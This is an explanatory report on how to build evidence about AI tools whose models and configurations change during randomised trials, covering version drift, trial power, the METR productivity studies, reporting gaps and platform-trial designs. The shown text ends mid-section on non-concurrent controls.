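# Evidence standards for AI systems that change faster than trials can run

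## AI versions, updates and the time a trial takes

An evidence standard is a rule about what someone must show, and with how much certainty, before a particular decision is made. Medicine has the most developed standards. A company that wants to sell a new drug usually has to show in randomised trials that patients who take it do better than patients who don't, and a regulator then decides whether to approve it. The rule works partly because the drug stays the same, so a tablet sold ten years later contains the molecule that the trial tested.

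A trial of whether an AI tool helps a hospital, school or company can easily take a year. During that year, the developer may replace the underlying model several times. The organization then has careful evidence about a version it can no longer get. Without comparable evidence about the current version, it still has to decide whether to start using the tool, accept an update, or stop using it.

### What makes up a version

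Most of the AI products in question contain a large language model, a program that produces text from patterns it picked up in training. The model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, usually adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's input), tools such as web search, documents from which the system retrieves passages, and filters that block some requests or answers. Often another company trained the model, and the deployer builds on this "foundation model" without access to its internals. In this report, a "version" is one fixed configuration of all these parts.

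*Version Drift*, from the newsletter tairc, categorizes the changes that can occur while a system's name stays the same. The weights may change, or the configuration around them, or the pipeline that feeds them, for example when somebody rebuilds the document index. The test can change too. If an evaluator patches the scoring script or replaces the automated judge, the score can change even though the system hasn't.

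Changes outside a model's weights can make an AI system perform worse. In spring 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traced a month of complaints about its programming assistant, Claude Code, to three such changes, described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning before an answer, and on April 7 it reversed that. On March 26 it shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle, but a bug cleared it at every turn. The assistant lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 the company added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies, then removed it four days later after a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one test. Developers who called the same models directly were unaffected.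 A trial of Claude Code during those seven weeks would have spanned six version changes, even though the model stayed the same.

### Snapshots, aliases and who can change them

Developers offer their models under two kinds of name. A snapshot is a fixed release, often with a date in its name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias points to whichever release the developer currently assigns to it. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes one such alias, chat-latest, which tracks the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced it in May 2026 and had moved it to a newer snapshot five times by late November. GPT-4o similarly went through five major updates in its first year. Google "hot-swaps" the model behind its "latest" aliases with each release and gives two weeks' notice by email.

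A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a snapshot. Even a snapshot fixes only the model. Anthropic warns that the systems around it, including safety classifiers and the logic that picks each next word, can change and slightly alter behaviour.

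Names in consumer apps identify versions even less precisely. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several changes made under the single name GPT-5.2 in early 2026. On January 10 the company shortened the model's reasoning time in ChatGPT, and accidentally did the same for the "extended" setting. On January 22 it rewrote the default personality. It shortened the standard reasoning time again on February 3, restored the extended reasoning time on February 4, and updated the Instant model on February 10.

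The developer, the deployer and the cloud vendor can each change a version. The deployer can do it by editing a prompt or adding a document. Microsoft, which rents out models from OpenAI and others, lets customers choose among three policies: move to a new default version when it appears, move when the current version expires, or never move automatically. Under the last policy, the customer's application stops working when its version retires. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before it changes a default. If a clinic buys a tool from a supplier who rents the model from a cloud vendor, it may therefore get a new model because of a setting somebody chose at installation.

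### What a trial estimates

A randomised controlled trial (RCT) randomly assigns people to an intervention or a comparison. For example, one group might get an AI coaching assistant plus usual care, while the other gets usual care alone. If doctors chose who got the assistant, they might pick their more motivated patients, who would do better anyway. Random assignment balances motivation, age and all other characteristics between the groups on average, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is caused by the assistant.

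Or rather, of whatever the trial gave people under that name. Statisticians use the word estimand for the exact effect that a trial sets out to estimate. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, lists five attributes that fix it:

- the population, for instance adults with high blood pressure at a group of clinics
- the treatments under comparison
- the endpoint, for instance blood pressure under control after six months
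- the summary measure, for instance the difference between two percentages
- the handling of "intercurrent events", which are events after randomisation, such as a patient giving up the treatment

AI updates complicate two of the five attributes of an estimand. One is the treatment, which needs a complete description. For internet therapy, *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* includes the number of modules, whether patients may take antidepressants, and what happens in an emergency. The program is only the main component of the treatment. By the same rule, the description of an AI assistant would include the model snapshot, the prompt, the tools and the filters.

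An update in mid-trial then looks like an intercurrent event, and the trialists have to say in advance how they will handle it. *Are estimands being correctly used?* describes one established option, the treatment policy strategy, which treats the event as irrelevant. The trial then estimates the effect of offering the assistant together with whatever updates arrive. Trialists can instead keep every part of the assistant fixed and estimate the effect of one version. Both options are reasonable, but if the trialists choose neither, readers won't know which effect the result refers to.

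A meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of language models in mental health care grouped results under "GPT-4". Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, objected that the pooled figure matched no single system that a clinician could deploy. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors' Reply*, agreed that one label can cover different versions, but pointed out that the interventions in such reviews are rarely identical. This is a fair answer, but it leaves open how much versions can differ before an average across them stops being meaningful.

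### Forty-six weeks against a release calendar

How long a trial takes depends mostly on how many people it needs, and that depends on statistical power: the probability that the trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose that 60% of patients have their blood pressure under control with usual care, and that the assistant would raise this to 64%. The trialists accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding this one. The usual formula gives, for each arm of the trial,

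n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.64 × 0.36) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 2,300 people.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much individual outcomes vary, and 0.04 is the difference to detect. At 50 recruits per arm per week, enrolment takes 46 weeks. Follow-up then takes six months, before analysis and publication.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects take far more people to detect. Detecting a rise from 60% to 68% would take about 560 people per arm, or 11 weeks. Detecting a rise from 60% to 62% would take about 9,300 per arm, or more than three and a half years at the same pace.

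OpenAI's *Changelog* gives release dates to compare with the trial's timeline. The table shows the main releases after GPT-5, as if the trial had opened on the day GPT-5 came out. It leaves out smaller and specialised models.

| Release | Date | Weeks into the trial | Recruits per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 13, 2025 | 14 | 700 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 | 18 | 900 |
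| GPT-5.4 | Mar 5, 2026 | 30 | 1,500 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 24, 2026 | 37 | 1,850 |
| GPT-5.6 | Jul 9, 2026 | 48 | complete |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 3, 2026 | 56 | complete |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Nov 17, 2026 | 67 | complete |

Four successors to GPT-5 arrive before the last patient enrols, but the trial could have stayed on GPT-5 for a while. In ChatGPT, it could have used the model for 27 weeks, until OpenAI withdrew it there on February 13, 2026. By then, the trial would have enrolled a little under three-fifths of its patients. It could have used GPT-5 for longer through the API, the interface other companies' software uses to call the model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires otherwise. On June 11, 2026, it announced that it would shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on December 11. Enrolment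 would have finished on June 25, 24 weeks before the shutdown, so the last patients would have lost the assistant about two weeks before their six months of follow-up ended.

The trial is therefore just about feasible if the deployer pins the snapshot from the first day and recruits on schedule, but its result would appear after the model was no longer available. More clinics would shorten the trial by speeding up enrolment, which would take under five weeks at 500 recruits per arm per week, but follow-up would still take six months.

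### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Updates matter because successive versions of a model may behave differently. The best-known early evidence is from 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared answers to the same questions from the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. In one test, the prompt asked the model to reason step by step and then say whether a number was prime. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, so random guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while that of its cheaper predecessor, GPT-3.5, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 did better on some other tasks, such as questions that require combining several facts.

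Part of the reason is that the June snapshot skipped the steps and simply answered, and the average reply fell from 638 characters to 4. It called 98.7% of the numbers composite. Asking the model to reason step by step had raised accuracy by 24 percentage points in March but made no difference in June.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that newspapers asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber had confused capability with behaviour. A model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that companies repeat after the main run, easily changes behaviour and can leave capability about the same. Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the first version of the study, which had tested only primes. Accuracy on those had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes,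 AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that neither snapshot had really been checking whether numbers were prime, because the March snapshot called nearly all of them prime and the June snapshot called nearly all of them composite.

The final version of the paper includes composites and still shows a large gap, but this doesn't quite settle the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen composites with no factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that looked only at the last digit, and called everything else prime, would score about 84% on such a set. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers closely and found the logic mostly sound, with seven correct. But a much simpler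 method than a real test for primes could also produce the headline accuracy.

The dispute matters less to a deployer than it might seem, because a product that relied on that prompt would have lost 33 points of accuracy on the day of the update, whatever the model could have done with a different prompt. Capability matters for the repair, since a new prompt may restore the old performance. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists March 26, 2026 as the shutdown date of the March snapshot and October 23 as that of the June one, so the comparison can no longer be repeated.

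### Three questions for a standard to separate

People who ask for "evidence that the AI works" may want any of three things.

*Does this version work?* RCTs are designed to answer this question. They compare using the version with doing without it, and measure an outcome that matters to people, such as controlled blood pressure. The result applies to one configuration, or to a series of updates if the trialists chose that estimand.

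*Is it worse than the last version?* The difference between two versions will often be small. As calculated above, detecting a difference of two percentage points takes 9,300 people per arm, and both versions would be long gone by the end of such a trial. Deployers therefore mostly use fixed sets of test questions, which take hours. One danger is that a model can improve on one task and get much worse on another, as the 2023 study showed, so "worse" means little unless the task is specified.

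Whether a product line is safe to keep using depends on the harms found so far across all its versions, and on how quickly the maker notices and reverses a bad change. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems, and the company says users' reports allowed it to find them. A trial of the February version could not have detected the bug introduced in March.

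Each question applies to a different decision: adopting a tool, accepting an update, or continuing to use the tool. A standard that required a new RCT for every update would keep clinics on old models until the developer switched them off. Requiring one RCT at the start and nothing afterwards would mean accepting every later version on the basis of the first version's result.

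## Conventional randomised trials and how their results age

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run nearly the same trial of AI coding tools twice, starting about six months apart. Both the tools and the people using them had changed by the second trial.

The first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers and tested the AI tools available from February to June 2025. The developers had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. Each listed real bugs and features to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

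Because the coin flip assigned tasks rather than people, every developer supplied both halves of the comparison. A fast programmer couldn't tilt the result by landing in one group, which matters a lot with only 16 people. The developers also had to define each task before the coin flip. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or code submissions, and AI can raise those counts without getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code. Becker and colleagues measured time instead:

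S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. The estimate was +19%, so tasks took longer with AI. The confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from +2% to +39%. That rules out a large speed-up in this setting, but the slowdown could have been trivial or severe.

The developers had expected the opposite, forecasting that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

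The treatment in this trial was permission to use AI. Developers could pick any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 19% slowdown was therefore measured among experienced developers who could use the tools of early 2025 on code they knew very well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. They also warned that later models might well speed up developers in the same setting.

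### The second trial and the developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began the second trial in August 2025 to find out whether that had happened. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they didn't trust them. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider mix of projects together supplied more than 800 tasks.

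| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers the data only very weak evidence for the size of any change. Both of the later intervals include zero, so although AI may have gone from hindering programmers to helping them within a year, the first two rows do not establish this.

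The main problem was with the comparison group. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 by hand, because he might be assigned to do it without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier, but it attributes most of the effect to developers expecting more from AI.

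Withholding tasks where AI helps lowers the estimated time saving. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that take equally long by hand. AI cuts the time by 40% on half of them and makes no difference to the rest, so the average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks where AI helps, the trial includes 25 of those and 50 where it doesn't, and the average saving falls to about 13%. Assignment is still random, but AI helps with a smaller share of the tasks in the trial. METR therefore regards its estimates as probably a lower bound.

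It is hard to say how far these estimates fall below the truth. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the blogger TFD reanalysed the public data and found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample. The speed-up was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the estimate to 20%. TFD chose those assumptions to lean towards large speed-ups and gave no measure of uncertainty, so the 20% is best taken as a sign of how much selection could matter. It also can't account for missing tasks unlike any in the sample, such as the one that would have taken 20 hours by hand.

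Some problems arose after randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest no-AI tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look quicker than it is. Developers also struggled to say how long a task took when they used agents (AI systems that carry out long jobs by themselves), because they worked on something else while the agent ran. Some said that the quality of the finished code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions. METR judged these problems less severe than the refusals and the withheld tasks.

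The first result aged because the tools improved, as the authors had foreseen. The second trial had a deeper problem, because some developers refused to work without AI and freezing the model would not have brought them back. Once people rely on an AI tool, a trial with a no-AI group can recruit only those least attached to the tool. Drug researchers face a similar problem when a treatment becomes standard care, and they usually compare a new drug with the existing one instead of with nothing.

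### What METR tried next

METR listed several ways around the problem, each with its own drawback. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but even more people would refuse to take part, and the comparison would be less precise because each person would work under only one condition. Giving everyone the same fixed task would also stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would make the experiment less realistic.

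Methods without a control group are quicker but much harder to interpret. In one, METR (2026) used transcripts of Claude Code sessions to estimate how much time seven of its own technical staff had saved in January 2026. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks where they used it, which METR called a soft upper bound. Doing some tasks ten times as fast doesn't mean producing ten times as much value, because people also take on work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard may save many hours compared with doing it by hand, yet gain little if the dashboard wasn't worth those hours. So when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, it asked how much more value they thought they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The survey still relies on self-assessment, which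 was off by about 40 percentage points in the first trial.

METR's most recent experiment again randomises participants but no longer includes a no-AI group. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same script run faster, which in this case was a script that fine-tuned an AI model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour performance after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

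This design avoids most of what went wrong in the second trial. No participant has to give up AI or gets to choose the task, and METR counts only active human time, so it needn't decide whether waiting for an agent is work. The design estimates the gain from one model to the next. It can't show whether either model is better than working without AI, and a pilot on a single optimisation task is weak evidence about programming in general. But the gain over the old model is the more useful number for a deployer already using AI and deciding whether to upgrade.

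### Old models and health advice

Researchers outside software have also faced the objection that they tested outdated models. A University of Oxford study found that AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how people asked their questions. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, complained that the participants had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. By then OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life", since a better system may appear the week after publication.

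The complaint is fair about the error rate, because a figure for GPT-4o shouldn't be quoted as the accuracy of whatever ChatGPT runs today. It is weaker against the explanation for the errors. If people get bad advice partly because they leave out an important symptom, a new model won't make them describe their symptoms better.

The finding could still become outdated. A newer model might ask about the missing symptom before it answers, which would shrink the problem even if people had learned nothing. So the Oxford result is a good reason to expect the same trouble with later models and to repeat the study with one of them. A test that gives the model a complete, well-written case would not detect the problem, however new the model.

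Axios also described a study led by a Brown University researcher, who prompted models such as GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku and concluded that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. That conclusion rests more directly on what those particular models wrote, so it has less support once they are no longer in use. Similarly, the 19% figure in METR's first trial applied to the tools of early 2025, but the gap between developers' actual and perceived speed has remained useful. METR cited it a year later as a reason to distrust reports of very large speed-ups.

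### What the name "GPT-4" leaves out

Readers can judge whether a result has aged only if they know what the trialists tested. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the CONSORT guidelines, trialists should state which version of the algorithm they used. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 reports of 73 medical trials against CONSORT-AI. The field is young, with two of the reports published in 2023, eight in 2024, 39 in 2025, and 25 in the first few months of 2026.

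Only 17 of the 74 reports (23.0%) fully met the item on versions. To do so, a report had to name the version, say whether it was the one used in earlier supporting studies, and say whether it had changed during the trial. If it had changed, the report also had to describe the changes and the reasons for them. Many reports met part of the item, so the 77% figure does not mean that all those trials failed to name a model. Ko and colleagues found no sign that newer reports, or those that cited CONSORT-AI, did better.

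Naming a model may not help much. "GPT-4" could mean the March 2023 snapshot, the June 2023 snapshot, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, and the accuracy of the two snapshots differed by 33 percentage points on the prime-number test. An author who writes only "GPT-4" partly satisfies the item but doesn't tell readers which version the patients used.

The intervention includes more than the exact model snapshot. It also includes the system prompt, which only 20 of the 74 reports gave. A chatbot's website may add hidden instructions or web search that the same model lacks when researchers call it through the API. Results can also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next word. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o four emergency-medicine cases. With physical examination findings included, its leading diagnosis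 was right every time at a temperature of 0 and 89.4% of the time at a temperature of 1. The average number of different diagnoses it produced across repetitions rose from 4.5 to about 26.

Ko and colleagues argue that a trial report should give the base model and any supporting components, the version, the date of use, the route of access, the system prompt, and settings such as temperature. Of these, CONSORT-AI currently includes only the version. The date is easy to record and particularly useful, because if a trial used an alias, a reader can often use the dates and the developer's release notes to work out which snapshots the participants got.

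Reports are even less informative about what people typed. Of the 38 trials whose users were patients or other laypeople, Ko and colleagues found only one that fully described how the input to the AI was obtained, selected and prepared. In most trials people wrote what they liked. That is realistic, but the Oxford study suggests that the way people ask may be the part of a result most likely to carry over to the next model, and these trials hardly describe it. Only 27 of the 74 reports fully covered the AI's mistakes, including how the researchers found them and what they implied, so a clinic considering a later version usually couldn't learn from the trial which mistakes to look for.

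The trials are also small, with a median of 100 participants. Using the formula for the blood-pressure trial, a trial with 100 people split evenly between two arms would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 84%. It would probably miss a smaller benefit or a modest harm.

### Freezing the version for the length of the trial

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "pinning" the model, which means using one fixed snapshot throughout the trial so that the model doesn't change. None of the paper's 33 guidelines is devoted to versions, but it discusses them in several places. It recommends that researchers disclose the model, version, parameters and prompts, and check whether their conclusions still hold if the AI system changes during the study. It also recommends that they state which AI systems the result covers and treat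 any wider claim as needing more evidence.

The paper offers a template for stating a finding with its limits. Applied to METR's first trial, it gives something like this: between February and June 2025, among experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, permission to use AI increased task time by 19% (interval 2% to 39%) compared with no generative AI. Newspapers will leave out many of these limits, but the full statement is hard to call outdated because it covers only those months.

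Another of the guidelines makes the ageing problem worse. For new claims about the effects of AI, the paper recommends accepting only a 0.5% risk of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%, which raises the critical value in the sample-size formula from 1.96 to 2.81. To detect a rise from 60% to 68%, a trial would then need about 950 people per arm instead of 560, and enrolment at 50 per arm per week would take 19 weeks instead of 11. The paper relaxes the threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. In a field full of small studies, the stricter rule would screen out chance findings, but the longer enrolment also gives the developer more time to replace the model. Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines turn out better.

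A trial can show whether AI had an effect without freezing the model, but freezing makes the result easier to interpret. If the model changes halfway through and everyone in the AI group gets the update on the same day, a difference between the groups is still due to AI, because AI was assigned at random. However, the result averages over two versions, and readers can't tell whether one helped and the other did harm. With a frozen version, the effect belongs to one known configuration, so the result is much easier to interpret and repeat, at least while the snapshot remains available.

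Freezing the model affects only the AI group, while people in the control group can still open a free chatbot at home. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of a major update mid-study that prompts the control group to start using public tools. In a long trial, the control group could end up with a better model than the people assigned to AI, which would make a useful product look useless. Trialists can monitor what both groups use, but they can't easily stop people from using a chatbot on their own phones.

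Freezing the model can also make the tested product differ from the consumer app from the first day, because a snapshot pinned through the API may have different instructions, tools and filters. If the public uses the app, the trial gives a clear result for a product that few people use.

A strict freeze also blocks safety fixes. If the developer discovers that a model gives dangerous advice about doses and corrects this in the next release, patients in the trial stay on the faulty version. No ethics committee should accept this, even though allowing fixes means the model is no longer strictly frozen. The protocol should specify in advance which fixes the trialists will allow, who decides, and how the analysis will treat patients enrolled before and after a fix.

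Whether to freeze the model during a trial depends on which version the deployer will be able to use afterwards. A hospital that calls a pinned snapshot through the API, and can keep it for a year or more after the result, should test that snapshot. A clinic whose supplier updates the model automatically would learn little from a frozen trial, because it couldn't buy the frozen version. It would do better to allow the updates, under the treatment policy strategy, and record which version each patient had at each visit. However, no single version may then have enough patients to estimate its effect separately, unless the trialists plan from the start to add new versions as separate arms.

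## Platform trials with successive versions as arms

*Platform trials* (Mahar, Webb and colleagues, 2025) defines a platform trial as a randomised trial that compares at least one intervention with a control and can add or remove interventions while it is under way, following rules in a master protocol. Medical researchers had registered 127 such trials, with 823 arms in total, by July 2022. The arms are usually drugs or other treatments, but they could also be successive versions of an AI system.

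### How a platform trial runs

The master protocol sets, for every arm, who can take part, how the trialists randomise them, the main outcome, the timing of interim analyses (looks at the data before the trial ends), and the rules for opening and closing arms. Trialists add a new treatment by amending the protocol, and they test it using the trial's existing hospitals, staff and data systems.

Mahar and colleagues give an example of a trial that starts with two arms, a control and Arm 2. At the second interim analysis, the trialists drop Arm 2 for futility, meaning it is unlikely to prove better than the control, and add Arm 3. They add Arm 4 at the fourth analysis. By the eighth, Arm 3 has proved better than the control, so they close the control arm and use Arm 3 as the control for any arms added later.

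*Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials* (Granholm, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) gives example decision rules for a trial with three arms and up to 10,000 participants. The trialists analyse the data once 500 people have outcomes, and again after every 250 more. Each time, they use a statistical model to estimate the probability that each arm is the best. They declare an arm the best if that probability passes 99%, and drop it if the probability falls below 1%. Once 1,500 people have outcomes, the trial can also stop if the remaining arms are practically equivalent, meaning the probability that they all lie within 2.5 percentage points of each other is above 90%.

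Trialists can also change the odds of assignment as results come in, which statisticians call response-adaptive randomisation. In the same example, each arm starts with a third of the participants. Later its share is proportional to the square root of its probability of being best, with a floor of 25%. Probabilities of 64%, 32% and 4% give shares of 51%, 36% and 13%, which the floor changes to 44%, 31% and 25%. More people get the promising treatments this way, but the trial may need more participants overall, and an arm that was lucky early on can keep its advantage for some time. Granholm and colleagues therefore advise limiting how far the shares can move.

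Frequent analyses raise the risk that an arm will appear better by chance, and no simple formula gives the size of that risk. Statisticians simulate the whole trial thousands of times with equally effective arms, and tighten the thresholds until few enough of the simulations, usually 5% or less, produce a false winner.

REMAP-CAP, a trial in patients with pneumonia, is one of the largest platform trials. It groups treatments into "domains", such as antibiotics and steroids, and can randomise the same patient in several domains at once. By mid-2025 it had tested or was testing 66 interventions in 18 domains, and had made about 24,500 random assignments among some 14,000 patients. Platform trials can also be fast. The British RECOVERY trial, a COVID-19 platform, showed the benefit of the steroid dexamethasone within a few months of the outbreak (Ferreyro, Patino and Ferreira, 2026, *Adaptive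 platform trials*).

Sharing a control group reduces the number of participants needed. Three separate trials the size of the blood-pressure trial, with 2,300 people per arm, would need 13,800 people, while one trial with three treatments and a shared control would need 9,200. But this only works if the arms are open at the same time. If each AI version replaces the last, each needs its own 2,300 controls, and the platform saves only the work of setting up a new trial.

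### Versions as arms

Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, propose using platform trials for AI in hospitals. Trialists would add new versions of a model as arms, drop old ones when they are no longer relevant, and repeatedly check safety in subgroups chosen in advance.

The running example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If an analysis suggests that the model is harming one group of patients, the trialists switch it off for that group, who return to standard care, while the trial continues for everyone else. In one scenario, the model's risk estimates have become inaccurate for patients aged 70 and over. Engineers recalibrate it, run the new version for seven days without showing its alerts to staff, and then put it into use. A conventional trial could also pause a harmful tool, but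 its protocol would not normally include a way to bring back a corrected version.

The proposal covers predictive AI, which turns patient data into a risk score. Fosset and colleagues consider their framework necessary but insufficient for language models, whose free-text answers to the same question can vary. This variation makes it harder to specify what an arm contains.

It is also unclear how big a change should open a new arm. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) evaluates TrialGPT 2.0, a system that matches patients to clinical trials, and recommends treating any substantive change to the model, prompts, retrieval, trial collection or matching policy as a new version. Yet its live evaluation used the current trial collection for each case, even though the collection changed every week. That is sensible, because an arm that lasted a week would yield almost no evidence.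 If each of the six changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 had opened a new arm, the arms between the first change and the last would have stayed open for nine days on average. A master protocol could reserve new arms for model changes and major prompt changes, and log the rest with their dates.

### What researchers have registered so far

By early December 2026, no platform trial appears to have randomised patients to successive versions of one AI system, or to have been registered to do so. The closest precedents each lack part of this design.

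CESAR is a platform study of AI tools for systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the research on a health question. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Under one master protocol, researchers compare the tools with people at screening abstracts, screening full texts and extracting data. Tools can join or leave after interim analyses. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, chose two of 48 submissions, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and planned to have results in the later part of 2026.

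In Gartlehner's slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a screening tool is dropped if it finds fewer than 80% of the relevant studies, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. The two thresholds come from a survey of what users expect. A tool that finds 93 of 100 relevant studies stays because its interval reaches about 97%, but one that finds 930 of 1,000 is dropped because its interval reaches only about 94%. A tool may therefore survive an early analysis only because there is little data on it so far.

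CESAR allocates tools at random, but it covers only 10 to 15 review updates over six to eight months, and its statistics are exploratory and descriptive. It also compares products rather than versions of one product. The researchers measure stability by running fully automated tasks ten times in one day, which shows how much the answers vary by chance but would not reveal an update a month later.

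The nearest clinical case is SAMURAI-Pro, sponsored by Oxford University Hospitals. According to its entry in the public trial registry ISRCTN, *Prospective clinical evaluation of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2026), the trial will test several approved imaging tools under one adaptive design until the end of 2028, comparing periods with the AI on and off. But each sub-study tests its own tool, and randomisation varies by sub-study. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, by Novak, Vaz and colleagues, describes the fracture sub-study as randomised. SAMURAI-Pro therefore has the overarching protocol of a platform trial, but no control group shared between versions.

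### Controls from another half-year

A platform trial that runs for years collects many control patients. Those who joined while a new version's arm was open are called concurrent controls, and those who joined before or after are called non-concurrent controls. Comparing the new version with all of them is risky because care may have changed over the course of the trial.

Suppose that staff at the clinics in the blood-pressure trial get better at treating patients, with or without AI. The trial enrols 1,000 patients per arm in each half-year, and these percentages reach their target:

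| Arm | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care (control) | 60% | 66% |
| Old version | 62% | 68% |
| New version | not yet open | 70% |

The new version gains 70 − 66 = 4 points over its concurrent controls. If the trialists pool all 2,000 controls with equal weight, the control rate is 63% and the gain appears to be 7 points. The extra 3 points come from the staff's improvement rather than from the AI.

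Pooling also makes the wrong answer look more certain. The confidence interval for the concurrent comparison runs from about −0.1 to 8.1 points, so the trialists can't quite rule out no effect. The pooled interval runs from about 3.5 to 10.5, which looks like clear proof of a benefit. The error equals the share of controls that are non-concurrent times the change in the control rate, here 0.5 × 6 = 3 points, so it grows as a trial accumulates old controls. If outcomes under usual care got worse over time, for example because sicker patients arrived in winter, pooling would make a new version look worse than it is.

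### Statistical corrections and what they assume

The most common correction adds a term for the period to the statistical model:

success rate = control rate in the first period + change since then + effect of the arm

With only usual care and the new version in the trial, the first-period controls add nothing to the estimate, because the model has to use the second-period controls to estimate the change between periods. The first-period controls become useful if another arm, such as the old version, spans both periods. If the old version's rate rose from 62% to 68%, the model estimates that the usual-care rate also rose by 6 points, from 60% to 66%. The model combines this second, less precise estimate of the control rate with the direct estimate from the second-period controls.

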